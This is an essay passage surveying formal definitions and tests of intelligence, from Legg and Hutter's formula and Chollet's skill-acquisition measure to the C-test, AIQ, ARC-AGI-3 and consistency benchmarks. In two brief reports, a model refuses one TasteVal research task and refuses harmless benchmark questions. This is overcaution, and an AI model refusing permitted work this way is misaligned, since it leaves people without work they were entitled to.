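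The boundary between agent and environment is therefore clear for a program but not for a person. Knowledge can also work like money. A commenter on Yudkowsky's measure imagined giving the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot could then achieve far more than Einstein, and his advantage would be entirely in his head. The password adds very little to his universal intelligence, because it helps only in environments where the account exists, and these take many bits to describe and so have very little weight. A harder case is someone who spends a billion dollars on computers and lets them make her decisions. If the computers count as part of the agent, buying them may improve its policy in a great many environments and so raise its universal intelligence.

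The essay suggests another distinction, that intelligence helps an agent choose good plans as well as carry them out, while wealth and strength mostly help with carrying them out. A well-meaning person with a harmful plan will do more harm if she becomes rich, but might abandon the plan if she becomes better at reasoning. This distinction fits McCarthy's word "computational", but it still doesn't settle whether someone whose computers choose her plans has become more intelligent or is only getting outside help.

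### Dividing results by resources

Yudkowsky answered Hanson by including the word "efficient" in his definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. Luke Muehlhauser illustrates this in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* by imagining that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. The money would increase Muehlhauser's ability to achieve goals but not his intelligence, so he proposes measuring intelligence by dividing an agent's optimization power across many domains by the resources it uses.

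Inefficiency is also why Yudkowsky rates natural selection as unintelligent. Natural selection produced both bees and beavers, so it works across domains, but it needs millions of actual experiments to find what works. Yudkowsky thought human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would have produced far better designs.

Dividing optimisation by resources gives strange results if taken literally. Suppose one agent gets 20 bits of optimisation from 10 units of resources, and another gets 4 bits from 1 unit. The first gets 2 bits per unit and the second gets 4, so the second counts as twice as intelligent. But 20 bits is a one-in-a-million result, while 4 bits is a one-in-16 result that about 16 random tries would match. The comparison would be fair if the second agent could get ten times as many bits from ten times the resources, but bits usually grow much more slowly than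 that. If it works by trying options at random, ten times as many tries add only about 3.3 bits, which would bring it to roughly 7 bits with the same 10 units. An agent can also score highly while doing very little, since 1 bit from a hundredth of a unit gives a score of 100.

MIRI adopted the same definition in 2013 but admitted that it was vague, and suggested a penalty for resource use as a step towards precision. For example, one agent might score 20 bits before the penalty using 10 units of resources, while another scores 4 bits using 1 unit. The first agent leads by 10 to 3 if the penalty is 1 bit per unit, but the second leads by 2 to 0 if it is 2 bits. The ranking can therefore depend on the size of the penalty, which someone has to choose.

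Agents usually need several kinds of resource, which makes prices harder to avoid. Suppose two programs reach the same result, one with 2 hours of computing and 8 gigabytes of memory, and the other with 4 hours and 4 gigabytes. If an hour and a gigabyte each cost $1, the totals are $10 and $8, so the second program is more efficient. If an hour costs $3 instead, the totals are $14 and $16, so the first is more efficient. A company could use market prices, but Yudkowsky objected that this only leaves the valuation to investors, who may value things stupidly. Market prices also wouldn't help measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because the economy sets them.

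It is also unclear what counts as a resource. Electricity, time, training data and the work that went into an agent's design are all candidates. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's definition worried that it might be circular. A diamond is little use to someone dying of thirst in a desert, so whether something is a resource seems to depend on what an agent can do with it, which depends partly on the agent's intelligence.

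Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by resources "really won't do". He recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on several inputs. One can then vary one input while holding the others fixed and see how output changes. Researchers do something like this when they study how people's output varies with IQ while their other circumstances stay within a normal range. Hanson did not know how to extend the method to all kinds of systems and tasks, or how to identify which inputs count as a system's intelligence.

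Yudkowsky conceded that division was "a very naive method" and said he might have to be content with a partial ordering, in which one agent is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. The partial ordering is easier to defend because it doesn't require weighing different resources against each other. But it cannot rank two agents if one does better with few resources and the other does better with many.

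### Savings over blind search

Brute force means succeeding by making a great many tries. An agent that picks options blindly will need about a million tries, on average, to hit a one-in-a-million target. Hitting it counts as 20 bits of optimisation power however long the search took. An agent that finds the target in about a thousand tries has used a thousandth as many, which saves about 10 bits. Blind search saves 0 bits on this scale, so an agent cannot raise its score just by making more tries.

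*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) uses such a scale to define biological intelligence as search efficiency. Its measure, K, is the base-10 logarithm of the cost of a random search divided by the cost of the organism's own search. If a random search takes a million tries and the organism takes a thousand, K is 3. The random searcher must have the same possible moves as the organism, at the same costs. This also controls for wealth, because the random searcher has every option that money gives the agent.

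The simpler example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal. It can reach food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its length, in roughly 100 seconds. An amoeba wandering at random would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds, so the real one is 150 to 200 times as efficient and has a K of 2.18 to 2.30. Another standard formula for random movement would halve these ratios and lower K by only 0.3.

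The other example is a flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*. In a solution of barium chloride, most of these worms lose their heads within three days, but by day 37 they have grown new heads that tolerate the barium. The activity of about 2,700 genes differs in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm has to find the right combination of ten of these genes, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tested one combination every 30 hours, testing them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm takes 37 days, so it is about 10²¹ times as efficient, and its K is about 21. (Elsewhere the paper gives the saving as roughly ten-billion-fold, which does not match this calculation.)

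Chis-Ciure and Levin call 21 a minimum, but it could be a large overestimate, because the calculation assumes that only one combination works. If one in a billion worked, the same number of cells searching at random would find one in about 34 years on average, and K would fall to about 2.5. K would also fall if changing a few of the right genes helped a little, since cells could then find the combination step by step. They acknowledge that K is only as good as the random search it is compared with. The amoeba's score is more convincing, because biologists have measured how fast these cells wander.

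### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would not have to search for good answers because its makers had stored them all in advance. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is finite, so a large enough team of programmers could in principle list every one in which one side always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. It continues in the same way after each new sentence.

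The machine could talk sensibly for an hour about anything, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he can play chess. However, Block thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own.

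Nobody could build the lookup machine, because there are too many possible conversations. An hour of typing might produce 3,000 words, and even two options for each word would give about 10⁹⁰³ conversations. Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, because he is arguing against the view that a capacity to respond sensibly is enough for intelligence. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this.

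Legg and Hutter accept that Block's machine could count as intelligent under their definition. If a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, they say, it has an amazing ability, and they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. The disagreement is partly about what "intelligent" means. Block says he uses it to mean something like having thought or reason, not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter want to measure degrees of ability, regardless of how a machine works.

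They also consider it either superfluous or wrong to include limited resources in the definition. If limits are unavoidable, every agent already faces them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The rat is a good counterexample to measuring intelligence as performance divided by resources. The claim that limits are superfluous is less convincing, because agents have different resources, and their results alone do not show which had more.

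Wang takes the opposite view and defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. He means that the system has fixed memory and processing power, and that new tasks can arrive at any time, have deadlines, and may be unlike any it has encountered before. A program that sorts a list by following complete instructions, with enough time to finish, does not show intelligence in this sense. Neither does AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, nor Block's machine, which already has every answer.

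Wang's definition requires only that an agent can run short of memory and has to adapt when it does, so a larger memory doesn't make the agent less intelligent, as it would if we divided by memory. But, awkwardly, if Legg and Hutter's imaginary supercomputer became so powerful that it never ran short of anything, it would no longer count as intelligent, although it could do more than before.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

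François Chollet, an AI researcher, treats knowledge as the cost that matters, instead of computing or money. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a given task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enough training data. Skill at the task then reveals little about the system. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task that the system learns to do well enough, the core of his formula is

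generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Chollet measures all three terms relative to the amount of information in the shortest program that solves the task:

- *Priors* are the share of this information that the system has before training.
- *Experience* is the relevant information that the system gets from training, excluding anything it already knew.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share that would still be missing from the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples alone. It is zero if that program also solves the real task.

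The full formula averages the results over a chosen set of tasks and gives more weight to the more valuable ones.

Systems that reach the same skill on a task can get different scores. Suppose three systems do so on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.1, so it scores 0.8/(0.1 + 0.1) = 4. The second has the same priors but needs experience of 0.7, so it scores 0.8/(0.1 + 0.7) = 1. The third starts with the whole solution stored, so its priors are 1, it needs no experience, and it scores 0.8/1 = 0.8.

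Chollet's formula also divides by resources, but it measures them all in the same unit, so nobody has to decide how much of one resource equals a given amount of another. The result still depends on the choice of tasks, and nobody can calculate it exactly because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. In practice, Chollet tried to keep prior knowledge roughly equal by designing the ARC puzzles, which require only basic ideas such as objects and counting. The formula leaves out computation, so a system that tests a million possible solutions to each puzzle can score as high as one that finds the answer immediately, provided both started with the same knowledge and learned from the same examples. Chollet acknowledged that one could also measure efficiency in computation, time, energy or risk.

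### A measurement of efficiency in research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models use computing power in research. It tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, with each expert attempting one task. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. This kept differences in programming skill from affecting the comparison. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours.

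They defined efficiency as the ratio of the processor time two researchers needed to reach the same score. If the best human attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The average covers only seven tasks because the model refused to do another one. A factor of 2.3 is a saving of about 1.2 bits. The flatworm saved about 70 bits, but its saving was measured against a random search, while the model's was measured against the best of the experts.

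Comparing the resources used to reach the same score avoids the problem with dividing bits by resources, and giving everyone the same processor prevents a richer researcher from buying a better result. But the measure still depends on which resource is counted. Jaffe and Sherburn counted only the processor time that experiments used, and did not limit the models' thinking except through an overall limit of 120 hours. The gap was much larger in money. An attempt cost an average of $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

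Models can also save one resource by using more of another. When the researchers made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think more between experiments, its total cost rose by 53% and it used processor time 1.38 times as efficiently, though the efficiency gain was within the margin of error.

The models' progress also appears to be accelerating when measured by efficiency, but not when measured by results. The best models' efficiency with processor time doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

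## What tests built on these definitions have found

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, so a practical test has to replace the parts of the formula that can't be computed. The tester can replace the infinite set of environments with a sample of programs generated by choosing each bit at random. Environments then appear in proportion to their weights, with simple ones appearing more often, so the agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

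Trials must also end, so the tester fixes the number of rounds and discards any program that runs too long, because it may never stop. The tester has to drop the cap on total reward too, because nobody can check in advance whether a program respects it. A simple substitute is to limit the reward in each round.

Some tests also require a measure of each problem's complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but the computer scientist Leonid Levin defined a computable relative, Kt. It adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length, and takes the lowest total among programs that produce the same output. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps totals 30 bits, and a 25-bit program that produces the same output in 8 steps totals 28, so the longer program has the lower total. Kt is computable because a program that lists the output sets an upper limit on the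 total. A search can abandon any other program once its total exceeds that limit, so the search always ends.

### Letter sequences of known complexity

In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to grade the letter sequences that people continue in the C-test. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9. It continues with m, because each letter is three places after the last. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, so the next letter is g.

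The test includes a sequence only if every program of about the shortest length gives the same continuation. For example, it rejects a, b, b, c, c because the rule "the *n*-th letter *n* times" predicts another c, while "one a, then each letter twice" is about as short and predicts d. This requirement answers the objection that any continuation of a number puzzle fits some rule, at least for someone who accepts the test's programming language.

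In preliminary experiments with the C-test, Hernández-Orallo found that people solved fewer of the more complex sequences, and that their results correlated with their scores on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that, as far as they knew, no other formal definition of intelligence had yet produced a usable test. The C-test covers only part of what their own definition requires. It does not measure exploration, because the person taking it cannot affect which letters appear. Calculating complexity also took a lot of computation, since finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

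### Random programs as environments

In 2011, Legg and Veness sampled programs, which let them avoid calculating each program's complexity. They called the resulting score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their reference machine ran BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random values. In each round, the program had 1,000 steps to read the agent's recent actions and write a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. About 90% of programs finished in time. The test ran every program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acted at random would score zero on average.

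They tested six agents, with up to 100,000 rounds in each environment. In the longest trials the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

1. *Random* chose its actions at random and scored zero.
2. *Freq* usually repeated the action with the best average reward and ignored its observations.
3. *Q(0)* learned how much future reward to expect from each action after each observation.
4. *Q(λ)* did the same but also gave credit to earlier actions that had led to a reward.
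5. *HLQ(λ)* was a version of Q(λ) that adjusted its own learning rate.
6. *MC-AIXI*, an approximation of AIXI, learned a model of its environment and planned by simulating possible futures.

In shorter trials MC-AIXI fell behind, apparently because its complex model took longer to learn. The other agents kept their order. The length of the trial therefore affects which agent counts as more intelligent, as it did for the quick learner and the patient explorer. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per move consistently raised its score. Letting it use a longer history seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

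Legg and Veness expected this order and took it as a sign that the test behaves sensibly. This is fairly weak evidence, because several of the agents are refinements of one another and many tests that reward learning might rank them the same way. Legg and Veness had also searched for the settings that gave each learning agent its best score on the test.

Legg and Veness then checked how much the results depended on the machine. They changed the number of symbols its tape could hold from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, made the observations longer and allowed more computing time. The results stayed much the same, except that agents learned more slowly when there were more possible actions and observations. However, these were all small changes to one machine, very different from the contrived machines that can reverse a ranking. Legg and Veness acknowledged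 that they had only one data point, but found it encouraging that the first machine they tried had worked.

### People against a simple learning program

AIQ compared programs only with one another. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the same kind of generated task to people and to Q-learning, the standard algorithm behind three of the agents above. Each environment had three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the cells in fixed repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see every cell but had to work out which character was which and where each would go next. A player acting at random would earn zero on average.

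Twenty members of a university department each played seven environments, for 350 moves in total. They averaged 0.237 per move and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse when the pattern was more complex. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated its complexity by compressing it with ordinary file compression, a rough but easily computed substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

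Some features of the experiment favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on similar environments and kept the best. The people had only brief instructions and, unlike the program, couldn't forget the last environment when they started a new one. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues nevertheless thought the main problem was that the test was not general enough. Random patterns suit a simple algorithm and leave little use for social skills or for knowledge that builds up from one task to the next. The result agreed with a 2003 demonstration that a relatively simple program could score well on IQ tests.

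The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on the assumption that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, which makes the tie a flaw in the test. A defender of universal intelligence could instead accept the tie, since Legg and Hutter had suggested that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. The experiment can't settle which view is right, because its small, simple environments represent only a tiny part of what the formula covers. It does show that a program nobody considers very intelligent can do as well as a person on a test that samples mostly simple environments.

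### A C-test for language models

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) revived the C-test for language models. The reference machine is now a small language model, and its "programs" are hints in plain English. A hint's length is its improbability in bits according to the model, given the sequence. The running time is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the model processes. The difficulty of a sequence is the length of the shortest hint found that lets the small model continue it correctly, plus the logarithm of the running time.

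For example, H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O lists the first letters of the chemical elements, and the hint might be "chemical elements". A sequence such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 needs no hint. The models taking the test see only the sequence, so a weak model with the hint can certify problems that much stronger models fail.

The pipeline generated 151 sequences, and Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run on a modest graphics processor, certified 51 of them. Hernández-Orallo gave them to 12 models. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79, and the models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates from other benchmarks. The estimated chance of success for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, fell to a third at a difficulty of 190 bits. The hardest certified sequence had a difficulty of 380 bits, so the test could measure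 considerably stronger models, though it has few sequences in that range.

Hernández-Orallo also repeated the analysis with two other small models as reference machines, a larger change than any Legg and Veness tried. The table shows the difficulty at which each model's estimated chance of success falls to one third.

| Model tested | Qwen3-8B as reference | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
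|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283 bits | 190 bits | 178 bits |
| Claude Opus 5 | 266 bits | 182 bits | 177 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 153 bits | 105 bits | 97 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 160 bits | 94 bits | 125 bits |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 take the first two places with every reference machine, but the order of Haiku and Flash-Lite changes. Each reference machine certified a different set of sequences, so some of the variation comes from the problems rather than from how the machine measures them. The two highest figures for Qwen3-8B are extrapolations, since its hardest sequence was only 190 bits. Even so, the results support the moderate view that sensible choices of reference machine give the same ranking when models differ greatly in ability, but different rankings when they differ only slightly.

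Using a language model gives anything familiar to English speakers, including the kings of England, a short description. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges the bias towards Western culture but prefers an explicit starting point like this to an arbitrary machine. SuperARC, another recent test based on algorithmic complexity, is meant to exclude cultural knowledge and so uses mostly binary sequences. Its main finding was that language models asked for the pattern in a sequence usually gave the equivalent of "print the sequence". Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC doesn't rule out rival continuations of a sequence, and finds the result unsurprising given such narrow material.

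### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's ARC puzzles, which grew out of his definition of intelligence, began a better-known series of tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the latest, in which the player faces an unfamiliar game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player acts by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. Like the earlier puzzles, the games rely only on basic ideas, now including gravity, and use no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

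Experience is measured in actions. If a strong but typical human player finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model scores (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it takes 100 actions, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level the model doesn't finish scores zero. Squaring the ratio penalises brute force, and so does the design of the games. Apart from some introductory levels, the designers aimed to reject any level that random actions would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. Relative to random actions, finishing such a level represents at least 13 bits of optimisation power.

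When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The gap was very large, but the two results are not on the same scale. A game counted as solvable by people if at least two of the ten who tried it finished every level, however many actions they took. The model's score also depends on efficiency. Under the same scoring, a person who took twice as many actions as the human standard would get only 25%.

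It closed within months. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the adapted setup, at its highest reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

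ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected that models would still need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded. It doesn't consider the result proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world often lacks.

### Where the agent ends and its equipment begins

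The difference between 70.3% and 100% comes from the software around the model. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. The gap is largest at low reasoning effort, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one.

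The dispute began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and OpenAI published a higher score from a setup that kept the reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that only a standard setup allows a fair comparison. It now publishes both kinds of score. It says one shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the other shows how well each model performs with the tools its developer designed for it.

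Legg and Hutter's formula helps to explain why neither score belongs to the model alone. The formula scores policies, and a language model doesn't have a policy for a long game until someone decides how much of the history it can see. The model with its notes and the model with its reasoning preserved are different policies. The formula can score both, but it can't determine which is "GPT-6.2 Astra", just as it couldn't determine whether a rich person's computers were part of her.

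The comparison with people is a reason to count memory as part of the agent. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, and erasing those thoughts would have been unfair to them. But they could not run code. In another experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write its own programs for each game, including maze solvers and models of moving guards. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

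Another way to judge whether added software counts as part of the agent is to test whether it helps in games its designers never saw. Researchers at Duke University built software around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. In one variant of a game they had not seen, the software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another unseen game, the model scored 0% with or without the software. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that the scores of such systems partly measure the intelligence of the people who built them. In Chollet's terms, strategies written for these games are prior knowledge, which should count against the score. Preserved reasoning contains no knowledge of any game, so it seems more like part of the agent.

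The distinction also affects how to read the results of the foundation's public competition, which rewards systems built for the test. Tufa Labs won a small preview in 2025 with 12.58%, using a network that learned which actions would change the screen. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs also won the 2026 competition, with 72.56%. That score is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system would do on anything else.

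### Average success and consistent success

Most of these tests report an average, which can hide how often an agent fails. Suppose one agent always gets a reward of 0.9 in an environment, while another gets 1 nine times out of ten and 0 the tenth time. Universal intelligence assigns both the same value, but most people would much prefer the first agent for a task such as landing an aircraft.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for language models. Its test is not based on any formal definition of intelligence. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. The stricter score is the chance that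 a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions in a family four times.

The strict score can be far lower. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its ordinary score on that question is 83%, but four answers drawn from those six are all correct a third of the time. If the model does equally well on the other three questions in the family, the family's strict score is (1/3)⁴, or about 1%.

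| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer must be right. About four of those points arise because Kelly and colleagues count Opus's refusals to answer harmless questions as failures.

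A model can also get a low strict score either because it can't answer some questions or because it answers them inconsistently. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and independently, it would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time. It does much better because it gets most questions right every time and a few wrong almost every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much less consistent, and often gets the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half the shortfall to questions a model always fails and half to questions it sometimes fails. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involve misreading an image.

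People are harder to compare with the models. On one question from each family, people were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved and at least one of several earlier models had failed, so neither the human nor the model scores represent easy questions in general. Each person also answered a question only once, so the study doesn't show how often a person would get 16 in a row right.

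Legg and Hutter's formula partly accounts for consistency, because its sum includes environments that give no reward unless the agent answers correctly 16 times in a row, and an unreliable agent does badly in those. But the formula weights these environments by their complexity, not by how much anyone needs the agent to be reliable.

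## Objections to defining intelligence by success

Legg and Hutter defend their formula with an argument that supporters of other means-end definitions could also use:

1. Experts' definitions of intelligence converge on success at reaching goals.
2. The formal measure keeps what those definitions share.
3. So the formal measure captures intelligence.

When they presented the work at conferences, the most common objection was that it was obviously wrong, and the second most common was that everybody already knew it. Nobody who called it wrong could explain why, even when one of the two presenters followed a critic outside to ask. Other critics have raised more specific objections.

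### How far the definitions converge

Legg and Hutter based their informal definition on ten definitions by psychologists. They chose these because they saw a similar perspective in them, so some of the agreement comes from the selection. Even so, only two of the ten mention purposes or wants. David Wechsler wrote of acting "purposefully", and Robert Sternberg of attaining whatever one wants in life. Five mention adapting or adjusting to one's surroundings. Five mention something mental, such as judgement or rational thought, and the American Psychological Association's definition refers to overcoming obstacles "by taking thought". By this count, the experts agree more on thinking than on goals.

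Surveys don't show much agreement on a definition either. Chen cites a 2018 survey in which researchers and engineers judged nine definitions. The most popular was Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, which 56% of respondents agreed with.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* makes a more recent argument from convergence. It starts from five established definitions and lists four properties that would together satisfy all of them: motivation, predicting the results of actions, understanding causes, and learning from experience. The paper includes motivation partly because it interprets planning and solving problems, which one of the definitions mentions, as goal-directed. This is reasonable, since it is hard to plan without a goal. But even if the four properties are together enough for intelligence, they may not all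 be necessary for it.

The second premise is weaker than the first. The formula drops the condition about taking thought, because it places no limits on how an agent works internally. It also adds elements that none of the ten psychologists mentioned, such as weights based on program length and a vast number of environments that no creature has ever encountered.

The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. Keeping only what several definitions share tends to produce a broader concept than any of them. If one baker says a cake needs eggs and flour, and another says it needs eggs and sugar, the shared requirement is eggs, which an omelette also meets. Similarly, several counterexamples to the means-end definition meet the shared requirement but don't seem intelligent.

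### Cockroaches and bored children

Defining intelligence as "achieving goals in a wide range of environments" seems to make bacteria and cockroaches more intelligent than people, because they feed and multiply in a wider range of places. Chen gives the further example of tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing and extreme pressure.

A simple repair is to require a wide range of goals as well. Suppose a cockroach can survive in nine of ten habitats and a person without equipment in five. If survival is the only goal, the cockroach wins by 9 to 5. If each habitat has ten goals, and the cockroach can achieve two wherever it survives while the person can achieve eight, the person wins by 40 to 18. Someone still has to choose the goals, and a list that included tolerating radiation and digesting glue would favor the cockroach.

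Legg and Hutter's formula already includes this fix, because each of their environments includes a goal. It also treats the agent's body as part of the environment and scores only the choice of actions. A tardigrade's toughness therefore does not raise its score, and its way of choosing actions would probably fail in most environments that require learning. Chen doubts that requiring a variety of tasks is enough, and points to viruses that infect several species and to jumping spiders that hunt different prey in different ways. The spiders are a poor counterexample because some of them reach their prey by detours during which they lose sight of it, which is close to what Köhler regarded as a sign of intelligence.

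A child who correctly fills in a page of puzzles without caring about the result seems intelligent but is hardly pursuing a goal. One answer is that the child has at least taken on the task, perhaps to be allowed out to play. A better answer is that the definition refers to an ability, and people can have abilities they don't care about using.

The formula cannot give the second answer, because it scores what an agent actually earns. An equally able child who draws on the page instead would score nothing. Chen sees the same problem when comparing people with AI systems. A person may give up points in a puzzle game to have more fun, while a program may have been built only to score, and a child who dislikes marshmallows will do badly on any test that rewards success with marshmallows. The natural solution is to ask what the agent would achieve if it cared. An examiner can try other rewards,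 but a child who ignores all of them gets the same score whether unable or unwilling.

### Bad luck and half-understanding

Legg and Hutter gave one counterexample themselves. In their game with the $10 notes, the sensible player is shot for saying "yes" in the thirteenth round, while a dull player may live. They still consider the sensible player more intelligent, and say that using Occam's razor correctly can sometimes be better evidence of intelligence than a successful outcome.

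Like them, the formula favours the sensible player, but only because its weights match what such a player would expect. Suppose a player who dies keeps no money, and compare the sensible player, who always says "yes", with one who answers at random. Without the gun, the first makes $200 and the second an average of $100. With the gun, the first makes nothing. The second has an even chance of surviving and makes $95 on average if they survive, so the expected amount is $47.50. If the rule about the gun takes ten extra bits to describe, that version of the game counts 1/1,024 as much as the other, so it adds only about 5 cents to the random player's total. But on a reference machine that made the version with the gun ten bits simpler than the other, the random player would win.

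A different problem arises when a little more insight makes an agent less successful. Suppose three walkers want to reach a village beyond a frozen lake. The first takes the long road and arrives late. The second realises that crossing the ice is shorter, tries it and falls through. The third also notices where the ice is thin, avoids those places and arrives early. If these results are worth 10, −10 and 20, the second walker scores lowest despite having noticed more than the first.

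The usual reply is that the definition requires success across a wide range of environments, and the lake is only one. Insight normally helps, and only a rather contrived set of environments would make it harmful on average. If more reasoning did make an agent do worse across the whole range, a defender of the definition could accept that the agent had become less intelligent.

That reply makes "intelligent agents tend to succeed" true by definition, although it seems to be something people discovered. It also has plausible exceptions. In business, for example, a partner may trust only someone who is too simple to cheat. If enough situations were like this, the definition would count the simple person as more intelligent, whereas most people would say that intelligence had become a disadvantage. A definition in terms of planning and abstraction would leave open whether intelligent agents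 tend to succeed. It might rank most agents in the same order as a definition based on success, but it could also help to explain why some of them succeed.

### Whether intelligence includes choosing ends

The objections so far have accepted that intelligence concerns means rather than ends. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, separated two abilities that the English word "intelligence" tends not to distinguish. *Cleverness* is the ability to do whatever achieves one's aim. It is admirable if the aim is good and mere villainy if it is bad. *Practical wisdom* requires both cleverness and good character, which makes the aim right. A swindler can therefore be clever but not practically wise.

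The means-end definition describes cleverness, but some people think "intelligence" also covers part of practical wisdom, since we might call it stupid to devote a brilliant career to something worthless. Defenders can reply that this is a separate judgement about the person's values, and that combining the two judgements would make it impossible to call a dangerous enemy intelligent. I don't expect ordinary usage to settle the matter, because people use the word both ways.

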